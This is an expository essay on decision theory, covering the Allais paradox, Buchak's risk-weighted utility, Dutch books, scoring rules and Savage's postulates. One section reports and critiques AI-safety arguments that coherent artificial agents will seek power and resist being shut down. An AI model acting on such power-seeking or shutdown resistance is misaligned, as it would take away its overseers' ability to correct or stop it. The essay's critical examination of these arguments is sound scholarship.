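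If the draw produces a ticket from 12 to 100, it makes no difference whether Savage chose gamble 1 or 2, or whether he chose 3 or 4. His choice matters only for tickets 1 to 11, where both problems offer the same choice between the smaller prize for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of the larger one. He found that he would take the certain prize, so he kept his preference for gamble 1 and switched from 4 to 3. He thought he had corrected an error, and Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, cite the correction as an example of his normative use of the axioms.

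The table is the best argument for independence, because many people who study it feel, as Savage did, that the last column should not matter. The table doesn't show which choice to change. Someone who would take the 10-to-1 odds should switch from 1 to 2 instead.

But gamble 1 is the only one in which the person cannot end up with nothing, which is obvious when reading the table row by row and hidden when reading it column by column. One way to account for this is to say that someone who draws ticket 1 in gamble 2 gets nothing and also feels regret, which is worse than getting nothing in gamble 4. This preserves independence because it changes the outcomes.

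The philosopher Lara Buchak gave a more radical defence in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argued that a rational person can care about risk itself, even when the outcomes involve no regret or anxiety. Utilities measure how much the person wants each outcome, and probabilities measure how likely each one is. Buchak thinks the person must still decide how much a better best case makes up for a worse worst case. Someone who faces a gamble only once cannot count on good and bad luck averaging out, and Buchak thinks reasonable people can make this trade-off differently.

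Her theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to get at least. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. For three outcomes from worst to best, x₁, x₂ and x₃, the value of the gamble is

u(x₁) + r(chance of x₂ or better) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(chance of x₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

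If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that are less than certain count for less, and the agent avoids risk. Suppose nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2:

| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

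The risk-weighted values reproduce the popular choices. They also describe Ben better, who wanted $400 as much as Anna did but needed a 0.6 chance of $1,000 before he would risk it. We can now give $400 a utility of 0.5 for both of them and set r(0.6) = 0.5 for Ben, so that his dislike of risk no longer distorts his utilities.

The risk-averse agent in the table is vulnerable to a money pump that Gustafsson constructs against violations of independence. Suppose she owns $1 million. A trickster will draw one of the 100 tickets and, if its number is 11 or below, offer to swap her million for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Otherwise he will leave her alone. She knows she would accept the swap, since it is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, to her, and her million is worth only 1. Letting him draw therefore amounts to taking gamble 2, which she likes less than a certain million. So she pays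 him a small fee to go away, though she could have kept the million for free by refusing the swap.

She might resolve to refuse it, and Gustafsson would object as he did to the professor's plan. But his objection assumes that only what is still ahead should matter, which is close to the axiom under dispute, since both require her to ignore what would have happened on tickets 12 to 100. An agent who judges gambles as wholes has a principled reason to reject that premise, so the pump is unlikely to persuade anyone who wasn't persuaded by Savage's table.

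### Will exploitation make machines maximise expected utility?

Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires. Some writers on AI safety have used similar arguments to predict how machines will behave. They say that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes throw away things it values, and that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not do this and will therefore behave as expected-utility maximisers. Many then infer that these agents will seek power and resist being shut down.

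Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, which purported to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities. Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, wrote that "coherence theorems" supporting expected utility form "a very large family". He also suggested that if a highly intelligent machine goes in circles in ways too subtle for it to compute, humans will not see the circles either, so it may make sense for humans to treat the machine as coherent.

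Thornley replies that no theorem in this family proves the claim the argument relies on. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem begin with axioms about preferences and do not concern losses. Dutch-book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, comes closest. By this theorem, a policy for acting on observations avoids being dominated by another policy exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley finds that Omohundro's derivation overlooked completeness and continuity.

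A commenter on the essay responded with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and it never pays a positive total for a round trip. If it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to return from world 3 to world 1. The commenter acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cyclic preferences. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had merely left an assumption unstated. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, made the general claim more precise and set out to prove it false.

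Gustafsson's book fills part of the gap by arguing directly for completeness, but a machine might not satisfy the book's premises about rational choice. The objection to Thornley's policy was that an agent has no reason to care about options it has already turned down. That may trouble a philosopher deciding how to live, but a machine that follows the policy will keep its money whether or not it has a reason to follow it. If designers or training can produce such a machine, the threat of exploitation gives it no incentive to complete its preferences.

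It is also uncertain how strongly the risk of exploitation would push machines toward coherent preferences. A company board that votes by majority can prefer one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, even though every director's own preferences are transitive. Companies survive this in competitive markets, probably because rivals rarely get the chance to sell a board the same plan twice. A machine loses money only if somebody knows its preferences, can make the right offers and has no easier way to cheat it, such as lying. Removing every inconsistency would also take effort that could go into improving the machine's work. The pressure should be strongest where exploitation is likely and the inconsistency is easy to fix. This supports expecting approximate coherence in some areas, not a general law.

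Even a general law would predict little by itself. The professor who pays $60 to end up where she began maximises expected utility if her utility function gives the highest value to holding the full professorship after three trades. When outcomes are described in that much detail, any behaviour fits some utility function. To predict what a machine will do, we also need to know which differences between outcomes affect its preferences, and the axioms don't specify that.

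## Ramsey and de Finetti on betting odds as degrees of belief

Applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to the Mars ticket requires a probability that the ticket will pay. In the late 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently worked out how to derive such a probability from the agent's own choices. The simplest way is to ask how much the agent would pay for the ticket. Someone who will pay up to $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if Mars once had life seems to believe to degree 0.3 that it did.

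In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Ramsey called the old method of measuring belief by betting odds "fundamentally sound" but inexact. He thought it inexact partly because of the diminishing value of money, which Bernoulli had described, and partly because some people like or dislike betting for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson, 2014) quotes the passage.

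### Ramsey's method

Ramsey wanted to replace money with utility. He could not measure utility using gambles with stated probabilities, as von Neumann and Morgenstern later did, because he was trying to find out what probabilities the agent assigned. So he started with a proposition that the agent considers equally likely to be true or false.

The agent must not care about this proposition for its own sake, a condition Ramsey called *ethical neutrality*. "United will win tonight" fails the condition for a United fan, because she prefers a prize plus a victory to the same prize plus a defeat. "This coin will land heads" meets it for most people. To check that the agent treats heads as an even chance, we offer her two gambles. One gives a weekend in Rome on heads and a bicycle on tails, and the other swaps the prizes. Suppose she prefers the weekend to the bicycle but doesn't mind which gamble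 she gets. If she thought heads more likely, she would want the weekend on heads. We can thus identify a degree of belief of one half without using any probabilities.

The coin can then measure gaps in utility. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a gamble that gives A on heads and D on tails and a gamble that gives B on heads and C on tails. Choosing the first gamble gets her A instead of B on heads, but D instead of C on tails. Since she gives heads and tails equal weight, the utility gap between A and B must equal the gap between C and D. If B and C are the same outcome, its utility is halfway between those of A and D.

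We can now build a utility scale by giving $0 a utility of 0 and $1,000 a utility of 1. If she likes $300 exactly as much as a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing, $300 has a utility of 0.5. If she likes $120 exactly as much as a coin toss for $300 or nothing, $120 has a utility of 0.25. More comparisons like these will make the scale as fine as we like.

Finally, we ask what sum she likes exactly as much as a ticket that pays $1,000 if Mars once had life. If she says $120, the ticket has a utility of 0.25. Winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, so her degree of belief in life on Mars is 0.25. If we had gone by money alone, we would have put it at 0.12. In general, if she is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble that gives B if the event happens and C if it does not, her degree of belief in the event is

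[u(A) − u(C)] ÷ [u(B) − u(C)].

Ramsey only sketched the theorem behind this method, and Savage later combined his approach with de Finetti's.

### De Finetti's prices and the Dutch book

De Finetti's method needs fewer questions. The agent names a *betting quotient*, which is the price of a ticket divided by its prize. An opponent then chooses the size of the prize and whether to sell her the ticket or buy it from her. If she believes in life on Mars to degree 0.3 but names a quotient of 0.4, the opponent can sell her a $100 ticket for $40 when she values it at $30. If she names 0.2, the opponent can buy the same ticket from her for $20. She can avoid both of these bad trades by naming 0.3.

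Suppose she names 0.6 for "Mars once had life" and 0.6 for "Mars never had life". The opponent sells her a $1 ticket on each. She pays $1.20, exactly one ticket wins, and she loses 20 cents whatever happened on Mars. If both quotients had been 0.4, the opponent would have bought both tickets from her for 80 cents and collected $1.

This set of bets is a *Dutch book*, and the same method works against anyone whose quotients do not add up. For example, the first life on Mars could have begun there or come from elsewhere. These two events cannot both have happened, and Mars once had life exactly when one of them did. Suppose the agent's quotients are 0.2 for each origin and only 0.3 for past life on Mars. With prizes of $100, the opponent sells her a ticket on each origin and buys a ticket on past life from her.

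| | Ticket on "began there", bought for $20 | Ticket on "came from elsewhere", bought for $20 | Ticket on life, sold for $30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First life began there | +$80 | −$20 | −$70 | −$10 |
| First life came from elsewhere | −$20 | +$80 | −$70 | −$10 |
| Mars never had life | −$20 | −$20 | +$30 | −$10 |

The prizes cancel out, so only the prices matter. Let the quotients be q₁ and q₂ for the two events and q for "one or the other". If q₁ + q₂ is greater than q, the agent loses q₁ + q₂ − q per dollar of prize. If q₁ + q₂ is less than q, the opponent reverses all three bets and she loses q − q₁ − q₂. She can avoid a certain loss from these bets only if q = q₁ + q₂, which is the additivity axiom of probability.

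The other two axioms require that no probability be negative and that a logically certain event have a probability of 1. An agent who violates either is even easier to exploit. If she sets a negative price on a ticket, for example, she pays somebody to take a ticket that can only bring that person money. According to the *Dutch book theorem*, if an agent's betting quotients violate any of the three axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees her a loss.

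Avoiding a guaranteed loss would be a poor reason to obey the axioms if people who obeyed them were exposed to the same loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, that if the quotients satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. If we treat the quotients as probabilities, each bet has an expected value of zero, and so does any finite set of them. Such a set can't lose money in every state, because its expected value would then be negative.

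### What is wrong with a guaranteed loss?

The agent can refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also points out that the opponent could reverse the bets and hand her a guaranteed gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek used this symmetry to construct the "Czech book" argument, a parody which concludes that people *ought* to violate the axioms. He also showed that the parody fails if agents accept bets they consider favourable as well as those they consider exactly fair. An agent who obeys the axioms can then also get a guaranteed gain, for example by buying tickets on an event and its negation for a total of 90 cents. She will never accept a guaranteed loss, so violating the axioms has a disadvantage and no matching advantage.

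The loss is still only potential, because even someone forced to bet against a clever opponent could avoid it by announcing quotients that obey the axioms when her beliefs do not. Ramsey and de Finetti thought the deeper trouble was a kind of inconsistency. The agent in the table values a ticket on life at $30 but the two tickets on its origin at $40, although the two together pay the same as the first in every state. Pricing the same payoff differently is a fault whether or not anyone exploits it.

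However, she priced the two tickets separately, and the argument works only if a set of bets is worth the sum of its parts. Suppose the cautious agent has $100 and logarithmic utility, and is offered a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. She would pay at most $38.20 for it, and the same for a ticket on tails. But together the two tickets pay a certain $100, because each removes the risk in the other. She would also want at least $61.80 to sell either ticket, so she has no single price for the opponent to use against her.

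De Finetti's remedy was to keep the stakes small. With a $1 prize, the same agent would buy at just under 50 cents and sell at just over, both within a fifth of a cent of 50, which is close enough for most purposes. But small stakes don't always help. A geologist might think life on Mars is an even chance, and expect to have $200,000 if somebody finds it and $100,000 if not. If her utility is logarithmic, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when there is life, so she will pay only about a third of a dollar for a $1 ticket on life. Shrinking the prize will not bring the quotient any closer to one half.

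Small stakes do not help with Buchak's risk-averse agent either. Even if her utility is proportional to money, with the weighting r(p) = p² she would pay only up to 25 cents for a $1 ticket on heads and the same for one on tails, but she would pay 99 cents for the pair. She judges gambles as wholes, so she has no reason to accept that the pair is worth the sum of its parts. To persuade her, a defender of the Dutch book argument would first have to defend something close to the independence axiom.

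Berkovitz argues in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti meant betting quotients only to measure degrees of belief, though philosophers often read him as defining degrees of belief as betting quotients. De Finetti worried that bets could give misleading results because utility is not proportional to money. That worry makes sense only if the belief exists independently of the bet, since a betting quotient that defined the belief could not measure it inaccurately.

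### Replacing the opponent with a penalty

De Finetti also came to distrust the use of an opponent. According to Berkovitz, he thought that facing one led the agent to answer strategically instead of reporting her belief honestly. Suppose the agent believes in life on Mars to degree 0.3 and knows that her opponent believes in it to degree 0.6. If she names 0.55, the opponent will pay her $55 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is life on Mars. She values the ticket at $30, so she expects to gain $25, which she would forgo by naming her real degree of belief.

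In his later work, de Finetti preferred a *scoring rule*. The agent reports a number for an event and pays a penalty that depends only on the number and whether the event happened. The rule is *proper* if she minimises her expected penalty by reporting her actual degree of belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

De Finetti used a squared-error rule. If the agent reports x, she pays (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it does not. If her actual degree of belief is p, her expected penalty is

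p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is smallest, at zero, when x = p, and her report does not affect the second. If she believes in life on Mars to degree 0.3, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25, and reporting 0 raises it to 0.30. Some reasonable-looking rules do not reward honesty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the truth, her expected penalty would be 0.3 + 0.4x, which is lowest when she reports 0.

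The squared-error rule also penalises the agent who gives 0.6 to both life and no life. Her total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not there is life, whereas reporting 0.5 for both would have reduced it to 0.50. De Finetti showed that this kind of argument and the betting argument lead to the same standard of coherence. *Proper scoring rules, dominated forecasts, and coherence* gives conditions under which other strictly proper rules can replace the squared-error rule.

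The choice of rule matters, though. Under the plain-distance rule, reports of 0.6 and 0.6 on an event and its negation have a total penalty of 1 whatever the truth is, and so do reports of 0.5 and 0.5. No pair of reports can do better than another in both states, because each pair's penalties in the two states add up to 2. Anyone who uses scoring rules to argue for the probability axioms therefore needs a reason to prefer a strictly proper rule, and that reason can't assume that beliefs should be probabilities. The squared-error rule needs no such defence when it is used only to get an honest number from someone whose beliefs already obey the axioms. But the penalty must still be in something whose value to the agent is proportional to its amount, so the difficulty about money remains.

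### When the offer changes the belief

Rabinowicz and Eriksson raise a problem that would remain even if people valued money in proportion to its amount and enjoyed betting no more than anything else. The price an agent puts on a bet shows what she would believe if someone offered it to her, which may differ from what she believes now. They call this the problem of interference. Ramsey had noticed it and compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge that disturbs the field.

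Sometimes the bet affects the event. A man may be confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he bets on it, he may lie awake trying to win. Bets on the agent's own actions are even worse measures of belief. Suppose he could walk to work tomorrow but would rather drive. He won't walk to win a bet that costs $2 and pays $3, but he will for one that costs $2,000 and pays $3,000. The quotient is two-thirds in both cases, so whether he accepts depends on the size of the gain and reveals little about how likely he thought he was to walk.

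The offer of a bet on the history of Mars can't change that history, but it can be evidence about it. If a stranger who works on a Mars rover offers to sell the agent a ticket, she may suspect that he has seen disappointing data, and her degree of belief may fall from 0.3 to 0.2. If he offers to buy one, it may rise to 0.45. She will then pay at most $20 for a $100 ticket and sell one for at least $45, so there is no price at which she would do both. It would help to make the stranger commit to a price before he learns which side she will take, but in de Finetti's arrangement the agent commits to a price first and her opponent then picks the side.

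One reply is that every instrument has a limited range, and a thermometer that fails in a furnace still works in a kitchen. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that betting has no safe range, because the offer of a bet could in principle carry information about any proposition.

Another reply is that a disposition can exist even if testing it makes it disappear. An electric wire may be disposed to conduct when something touches it, even though a circuit-breaker would cut the current at the first touch. Similarly, the agent may be disposed to bet at 0.3 until an offer changes her mind. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this attractive, but they doubt that a disposition exists if testing it routinely destroys it. We could instead ask how she would bet if the offer carried no information, but we would already need to know what she believes to tell whether we had imagined that case correctly.

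They suggest that a belief is better understood by what it does, which includes tracking the truth and guiding actions such as betting. On this view, a betting price is evidence of a degree of belief, and it is good evidence when the stakes are small and the other party has no special knowledge. Scoring rules avoid the problem of the informed opponent, but they may still affect the outcome being forecast, as when someone forecasting his own sleep lies awake worrying about his score.

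Prices and scoring rules also depend on every bet eventually being settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Dutch book theorem guarantees a loss only if the bets are placed and settled, and de Finetti assigned probabilities only to events that somebody could verify.

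## Savage's derivation of probability and utility from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with probabilities and derived utilities, while de Finetti mostly took the value of money for granted and derived probabilities. Savage assumed neither probabilities nor utilities, and instead imposed seven postulates, P1 to P7, on an agent's preferences between acts. He proved that an agent that obeys them all chooses as if it had a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, call his derivation "the crowning glory of decision theory".

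### Acts as complete plans

An act assigns an outcome to every state, so each state must be described in enough detail to determine what every act would lead to. The cook with the sixth egg may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelette. Savage therefore includes this in the description of the states. There are then four states, because the egg may be good or rotten and one rotten egg may or may not spoil the other five. He includes later choices in the act, so "break the egg into the bowl" becomes "break it into the bowl and, if that ruins the omelette, have toast". If acts included every later choice, an agent would have to choose one plan for its whole life. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous", since nobody could plan even a picnic that way, and he meant the theory for smaller problems that an agent can consider in isolation.

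To state the postulates, let f ≽ g mean that the agent likes act f at least as much as act g, f ≻ g that it prefers f to g, and f ∼ g that it is indifferent between them. For an event E, let fEg be the act that gives the outcome of f if E occurs and the outcome of g otherwise. An outcome x also stands for the constant act that gives x in every state, so xEy is a bet that gives x if E occurs and y otherwise.

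### Ordering and the sure-thing principle

**P1** requires preferences between acts to be complete and transitive:

f ≽ g or g ≽ f; and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.

It forbids the professor's circle of preferences among her three contracts and leaving the jobs in Oslo and Lisbon unranked. Savage considered allowing unranked acts, but guessed that this would greatly weaken the theory without making it much more realistic.

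**P2** is the *sure-thing principle*. Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat was going to win. So he should buy now, although he does not know who will win. Apart from the principles of logic and perhaps P1, Savage knew of no other principle of choice that people accept so readily.

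The story depends on what the businessman would do if he *knew* the result, and Savage did not want to add knowledge to his list of undefined terms. P2 therefore concerns acts that give the same outcome as each other outside some event. As Pawitan and Lee point out, it involves four acts, whereas the businessman compares only two. They illustrate it with a race between three horses:

| Bet | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
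|---|---|---|---|
| On horse 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On horse 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On horse 1 or 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On horse 2 or 3 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Someone choosing between the top two bets gets nothing from either if horse 3 wins. Someone choosing between the bottom two gets $100 from either if horse 3 wins. In both choices, only what happens when horse 3 loses can make a difference, and there the two choices are identical. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers horse 1 to horse 2 to prefer "1 or 3" to "2 or 3" as well. In symbols, for any acts f, g, h and k and any event E,

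fEh ≽ gEh exactly when fEk ≽ gEk.

Savage applied P2 when he revised his choices in Allais's problem, ignoring the tickets that gave the same prize in both of the gambles he was comparing. Daniel Ellsberg later gave an example with urns in which the pattern of choices that P2 forbids in the horse race looks reasonable.

P2 lets us define preference *given* an event. We change f and g outside E so that they agree there, and say that the agent likes f at least as much as g given E if it likes the changed f at least as much as the changed g. By P2, it does not matter which outcomes the two acts share outside E. The definition does not require anyone to find out whether E obtains.

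The businessman's reasoning is now a theorem. Suppose that f ≽ g given E, and also given not-E. The mixed act fEg differs from f only outside E, where f is at least as good as g, so f ≽ fEg. It differs from g only inside E, where f is again at least as good as g, so fEg ≽ g. By transitivity, f ≽ g.

Savage called an event *null* if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only on that event. The natural interpretation is that the agent regards the event as practically impossible, but he might instead not care which outcome he gets if it happens. For example, a man with no heirs who cares only about his own spending might not care how much money arrives after his death. If the outcomes are sums of money, his dying tonight is then a null event, even if he thinks it quite likely.

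### Keeping tastes and beliefs apart

**P3** requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same way whatever event obtains. For any outcomes x and y and any event E that is not null,

x ≽ y given E exactly when x ≽ y.

Savage tests P3 on someone who is going on a picnic and can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. She prefers the bathing suit, but if she learned that the picnic would be nowhere near water, she would prefer the racket. If owning the suit and owning the racket are outcomes, she violates P3. Savage replies that buying the suit and buying the racket are acts, and that the relevant outcomes are experiences such as swimming with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. He thinks that if we describe outcomes carefully enough, no information about the world should reverse a preference between them.

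So P3 is partly a rule for describing outcomes. Suppose the descriptions are complete and the election result makes neither experience any better or worse. P3 then forbids an agent who prefers the swim in general from preferring the racket on the beach if the Republican wins. It also forbids the agent from losing a preference on learning that some event obtains, unless the event is null.

Together with P1 and P2, P3 implies a form of *dominance*. Suppose we divide the states into finitely many events, and f and g each give a single outcome on each event. If f's outcome is at least as good as g's on every event, then f ≽ g. Two agents who rank outcomes the same way must therefore agree about some acts, however much they disagree about which states are likely. Abdellaoui and Wakker report a 2020 proof by Lorenz Hartmann that Savage's other postulates imply P3. The proof relies on P7 and on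 acts with infinitely many outcomes, so P3 is still needed in a theory without them.

**P4** lets us infer beliefs from bets. Savage imagines a man who has taken a brown egg and a white egg out of his icebox. We ask him to name one, and promise him a dollar if it turns out to be good. We also promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so he has no other stake in the answer. If he names the brown egg, it is natural to say he thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one.

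For this to work, his choice must not depend on the prize. P4 says that if x ≻ y and x* ≻ y*, then for any events A and B,

xAy ≽ xBy exactly when x\*Ay\* ≽ x\*By\*.

Savage's fourth postulate forbids someone betting on which of two eggs is good from choosing the brown egg when the prize is a dollar and the white one when it is a penny. Savage admitted that people might do this because a penny isn't worth much thought. He preferred to pretend that thinking takes no effort, since he suspected that treating thinking as another act to choose would lead to an endless regress.

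Another violation, which doesn't involve effort, is more troublesome. An astrobiologist might rather receive $100 if a coin lands heads than if Mars once had life. But if the prize is a grant to study Martian fossils, she may prefer to receive it if Mars once had life, because winning on the coin could leave her with a grant and no fossils to study. These preferences violate P4, though her opinion about Mars is the same in both cases. Savage would again deal with this by redescribing the outcomes, this time as what she gets to do with the grant.

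**P5** requires only that x ≻ y for some outcomes x and y. It excludes an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, because that agent's choices would fit every probability equally well.

### From bets to "more likely than"

We can now say that an agent considers A at least as likely as B if the agent likes a prize on A at least as much as the same prize on B. P4 guarantees that the comparison doesn't depend on which prize we use. Savage shows that under P1 to P5 this relation is complete and transitive, that no event is less likely than an impossible one, and that a certain event is more likely than an impossible one.

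The ordering also behaves like addition. If an event overlaps neither A nor B, adding it to both does not change their order. For example, suppose the agent thinks it more likely that the first life on Mars began there than that it came from elsewhere. She must then think "it began there, or there was never any life" more likely than "it came from elsewhere, or there was never any life". Bets on these two events both pay if there was never any life, so under P2 that case cannot affect which bet she prefers.

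Savage derives the additivity of probability by comparing only bets that offer the same prize on different events. Unlike de Finetti, he does not add up the prices of bets, so his derivation does not depend on how the value of money changes with its amount.

However, an order of events by likelihood does not always determine their numerical probabilities. If we know only that the agent considers life on Mars less likely than no life, any probability of life below one half fits. Some orders fit no probability assignment. Savage reports in a footnote to the revised edition that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved this in 1959 for finite sets of states.

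### Dividing the states finely enough

**P6** closes this gap. If f ≻ g and x is any outcome, P6 says that we can divide the states into finitely many events D₁, …, Dₙ such that, for every i,

xDᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xDᵢg.

We can make either act give x on any one of these events without changing the preference. For bets, if A is more likely than B, we can divide the states into events so unlikely that B together with any one of them is still less likely than A.

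Savage defends P6 with the example of a coin. Suppose you would rather stake some money on A than on B, and a coin will be tossed n times. If n is large enough, you should still prefer the bet on A even if the bet on B would also win on any one sequence of heads and tails chosen in advance. The coin doesn't need to be fair, as long as every sequence is unlikely enough. De Finetti and the mathematician Bernard Koopman had assumed instead that the states can be divided into arbitrarily many equally likely events. P6 implies this and somewhat more, but Savage thought P6 was easier to accept.

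P6 forbids treating any outcome as infinitely bad. Suppose you prefer $100 to $50, and let x be your death. A coin will be tossed several times, and if you choose the $100, you die if every toss lands heads. P6 implies that you would still choose the $100 if the number of tosses were large enough. The chance that a fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row is less than one in 10³⁰. Someone who refuses the risk however many tosses there are violates P6, just as the traveller who would accept no risk of being stranded violated continuity.

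Koopman had a different objection to P6. If a marksman fires at a wall, an exact point on the bullet might hit an exact line on the wall. This has a probability of zero, but Koopman thought it more probable than an impossible event because it could happen. Under P6, any event more probable than an impossible one must have a probability above zero. Savage replied that real bullets and lines have some width, and that how to idealise them is a matter of mathematical taste.

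A deeper difficulty is that P6 depends on what states there are as well as on the agent. If the only states are life and no life, we cannot divide them finely, so an agent with any preferences at all violates P6 without having done anything foolish. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, which discusses Savage's axioms before turning to physics, accordingly classes most of the postulates as requirements of pure rationality but P6 as a "structure axiom". The natural defence is that an agent can always include a coin in its description of the world, but it must then have preferences about every act that depends on the coin.

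### Measuring the agent's probability with a coin

P6 lets us attach a number to the Mars ticket. Suppose that a year from now somebody will announce whether Mars ever had life, that the agent is sure the announcement will be correct, and that the issuer will pay every prize that day. Suppose also that someone will toss a coin ten times. The agent doesn't mind which of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences carries a prize, so they are equally likely for her.

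We now offer her a choice between the ticket and $100 if the coin produces any of a given number of sequences. She prefers the coin if it wins on 512 sequences, and the ticket if the coin wins on only 256. We halve the gap each time, and after ten questions we find that she prefers the ticket to $100 on 307 sequences, but not to $100 on 308. Her probability for life on Mars is therefore between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30. Twenty tosses would narrow the range to about a millionth.

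The general proof works the same way. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Uncertainty* divides the states into 2ⁿ equally likely events and finds the largest k for which k of them together are no more likely than the event in question. The event's probability is the limit of k/2ⁿ as n grows. For every n, any probability that fits the agent's comparisons must be at least k/2ⁿ and less than (k + 1)/2ⁿ, so at most one probability can fit.

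If the agent receives a real prize after every question, her earlier winnings may affect her later answers. Savage describes a solution he learned from the statistician W. Allen Wallis. To find out how a hot man ranks a swim, a shower and a beer, we ask him to rank all three, and then we draw two at random and give him whichever he ranked higher. Similarly, the agent can write down her choice for every number of sequences from 1 to 1,024, and we then honour one choice drawn at random.

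This method can measure the beliefs of some agents who violate Savage's postulates, so it doesn't require all of expected-utility theory. Buchak's risk-averse agent would pay only 25 cents for a $1 ticket on heads, which makes her look as if she doubted that the coin was fair. But the way she weighs risk affects the Mars ticket and the coin prize equally, so she too switches between 307 and 308 sequences if her degree of belief in life on Mars is 0.3.

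The coin does not solve the case of the geologist who will be richer, and value extra money less, if somebody finds life. She gives life a probability of one half but switches at about 341 sequences, as if her probability were one third. In Savage's scheme, the mistake is to treat "$100 more" as a single outcome, because her outcomes are total fortunes and the prize leaves her with a different fortune in each state.

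### From probability to utility

With probabilities in place, Savage shows that acts can be treated as lotteries, because only the probabilities of their outcomes matter to the agent. Suppose A and B are equally likely and do not overlap. One act gives x on A, y on B and z otherwise, while another gives y on A, x on B and z otherwise. By P2, we can replace z with y in both acts without changing the agent's preference between them. The first act is then a bet that gives x if A occurs and y otherwise, and the second is the same bet on B. The agent is indifferent between these bets because A and B are equally likely. Swapping outcomes between equally likely events therefore makes no difference to the agent, and Savage extends this result to any two acts that give the same finite list of outcomes with the same probabilities.

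Because the agent can divide events as finely as it likes, every such lottery corresponds to some act. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, when there are finitely many outcomes, P1 to P6 imply all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. P1 gives completeness and transitivity, P2 leads to independence, and P6 leads to continuity. Their theorem then gives the utilities.

The buyer who found $400 as good as a 0.6 chance of $1,000 can now express this without being told any probabilities. She prefers $400 to a bet that pays $1,000 on 614 of the 1,024 sequences, but not to one that pays on 615. If she gives past life on Mars a probability of 0.3, a ticket that pays $400 if there was life is as good to her as a 0.18 chance of $1,000 (0.3 × 0.6).

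The cautious agent with $100 needed a probability above 0.34 to buy the original ticket. Her choices between the ticket and the coin imply a probability of about 0.30, so she should decline.

### Infinitely many outcomes

**P7** extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Write g(s) for the outcome that act g gives in state s. P7 says:

if f ≽ g(s) given E for every state s in E, then f ≽ g given E;

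if g(s) ≽ f given E for every state s in E, then g ≽ f given E.

Suppose a machine will pay some amount below $100, depending on an infinitely precise measurement. An agent that prefers $100 to every amount the machine could pay must not prefer the machine to $100.

Together with the other postulates, P7 implies that utility is *bounded*, meaning that no outcome's utility can go above one fixed limit or below another. Savage did not prove this in his first edition, but Peter Fishburn later did. To see why it holds, suppose that utility had no upper limit. Then there could be an act f whose prize depends on how many tosses a fair coin takes to land heads, with a utility of at least 2 for one toss, 4 for two, 8 for three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds at least 1 to the expected utility of f, since ½ × 2 = 1, ¼ × 4 = 1, and so on.

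It follows that f is better than any single outcome. For example, an outcome with a utility of 1,000 is worse than a version of f that gives only the smallest prize if heads takes more than 1,001 tosses, and f is at least as good as that version. Now let g be the same as f, except that it gives a better prize if the first toss lands heads. By P2 and P3, g ≻ f. But f is better than every outcome that g could give, so by P7, f ≽ g. This contradicts g ≻ f, so utilities cannot be unlimited. A similar argument rules out unlimited losses.

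### What the theorem delivers

Pawitan and Lee's statement of the complete theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P7 if and only if there is a probability for events and a bounded utility for outcomes such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

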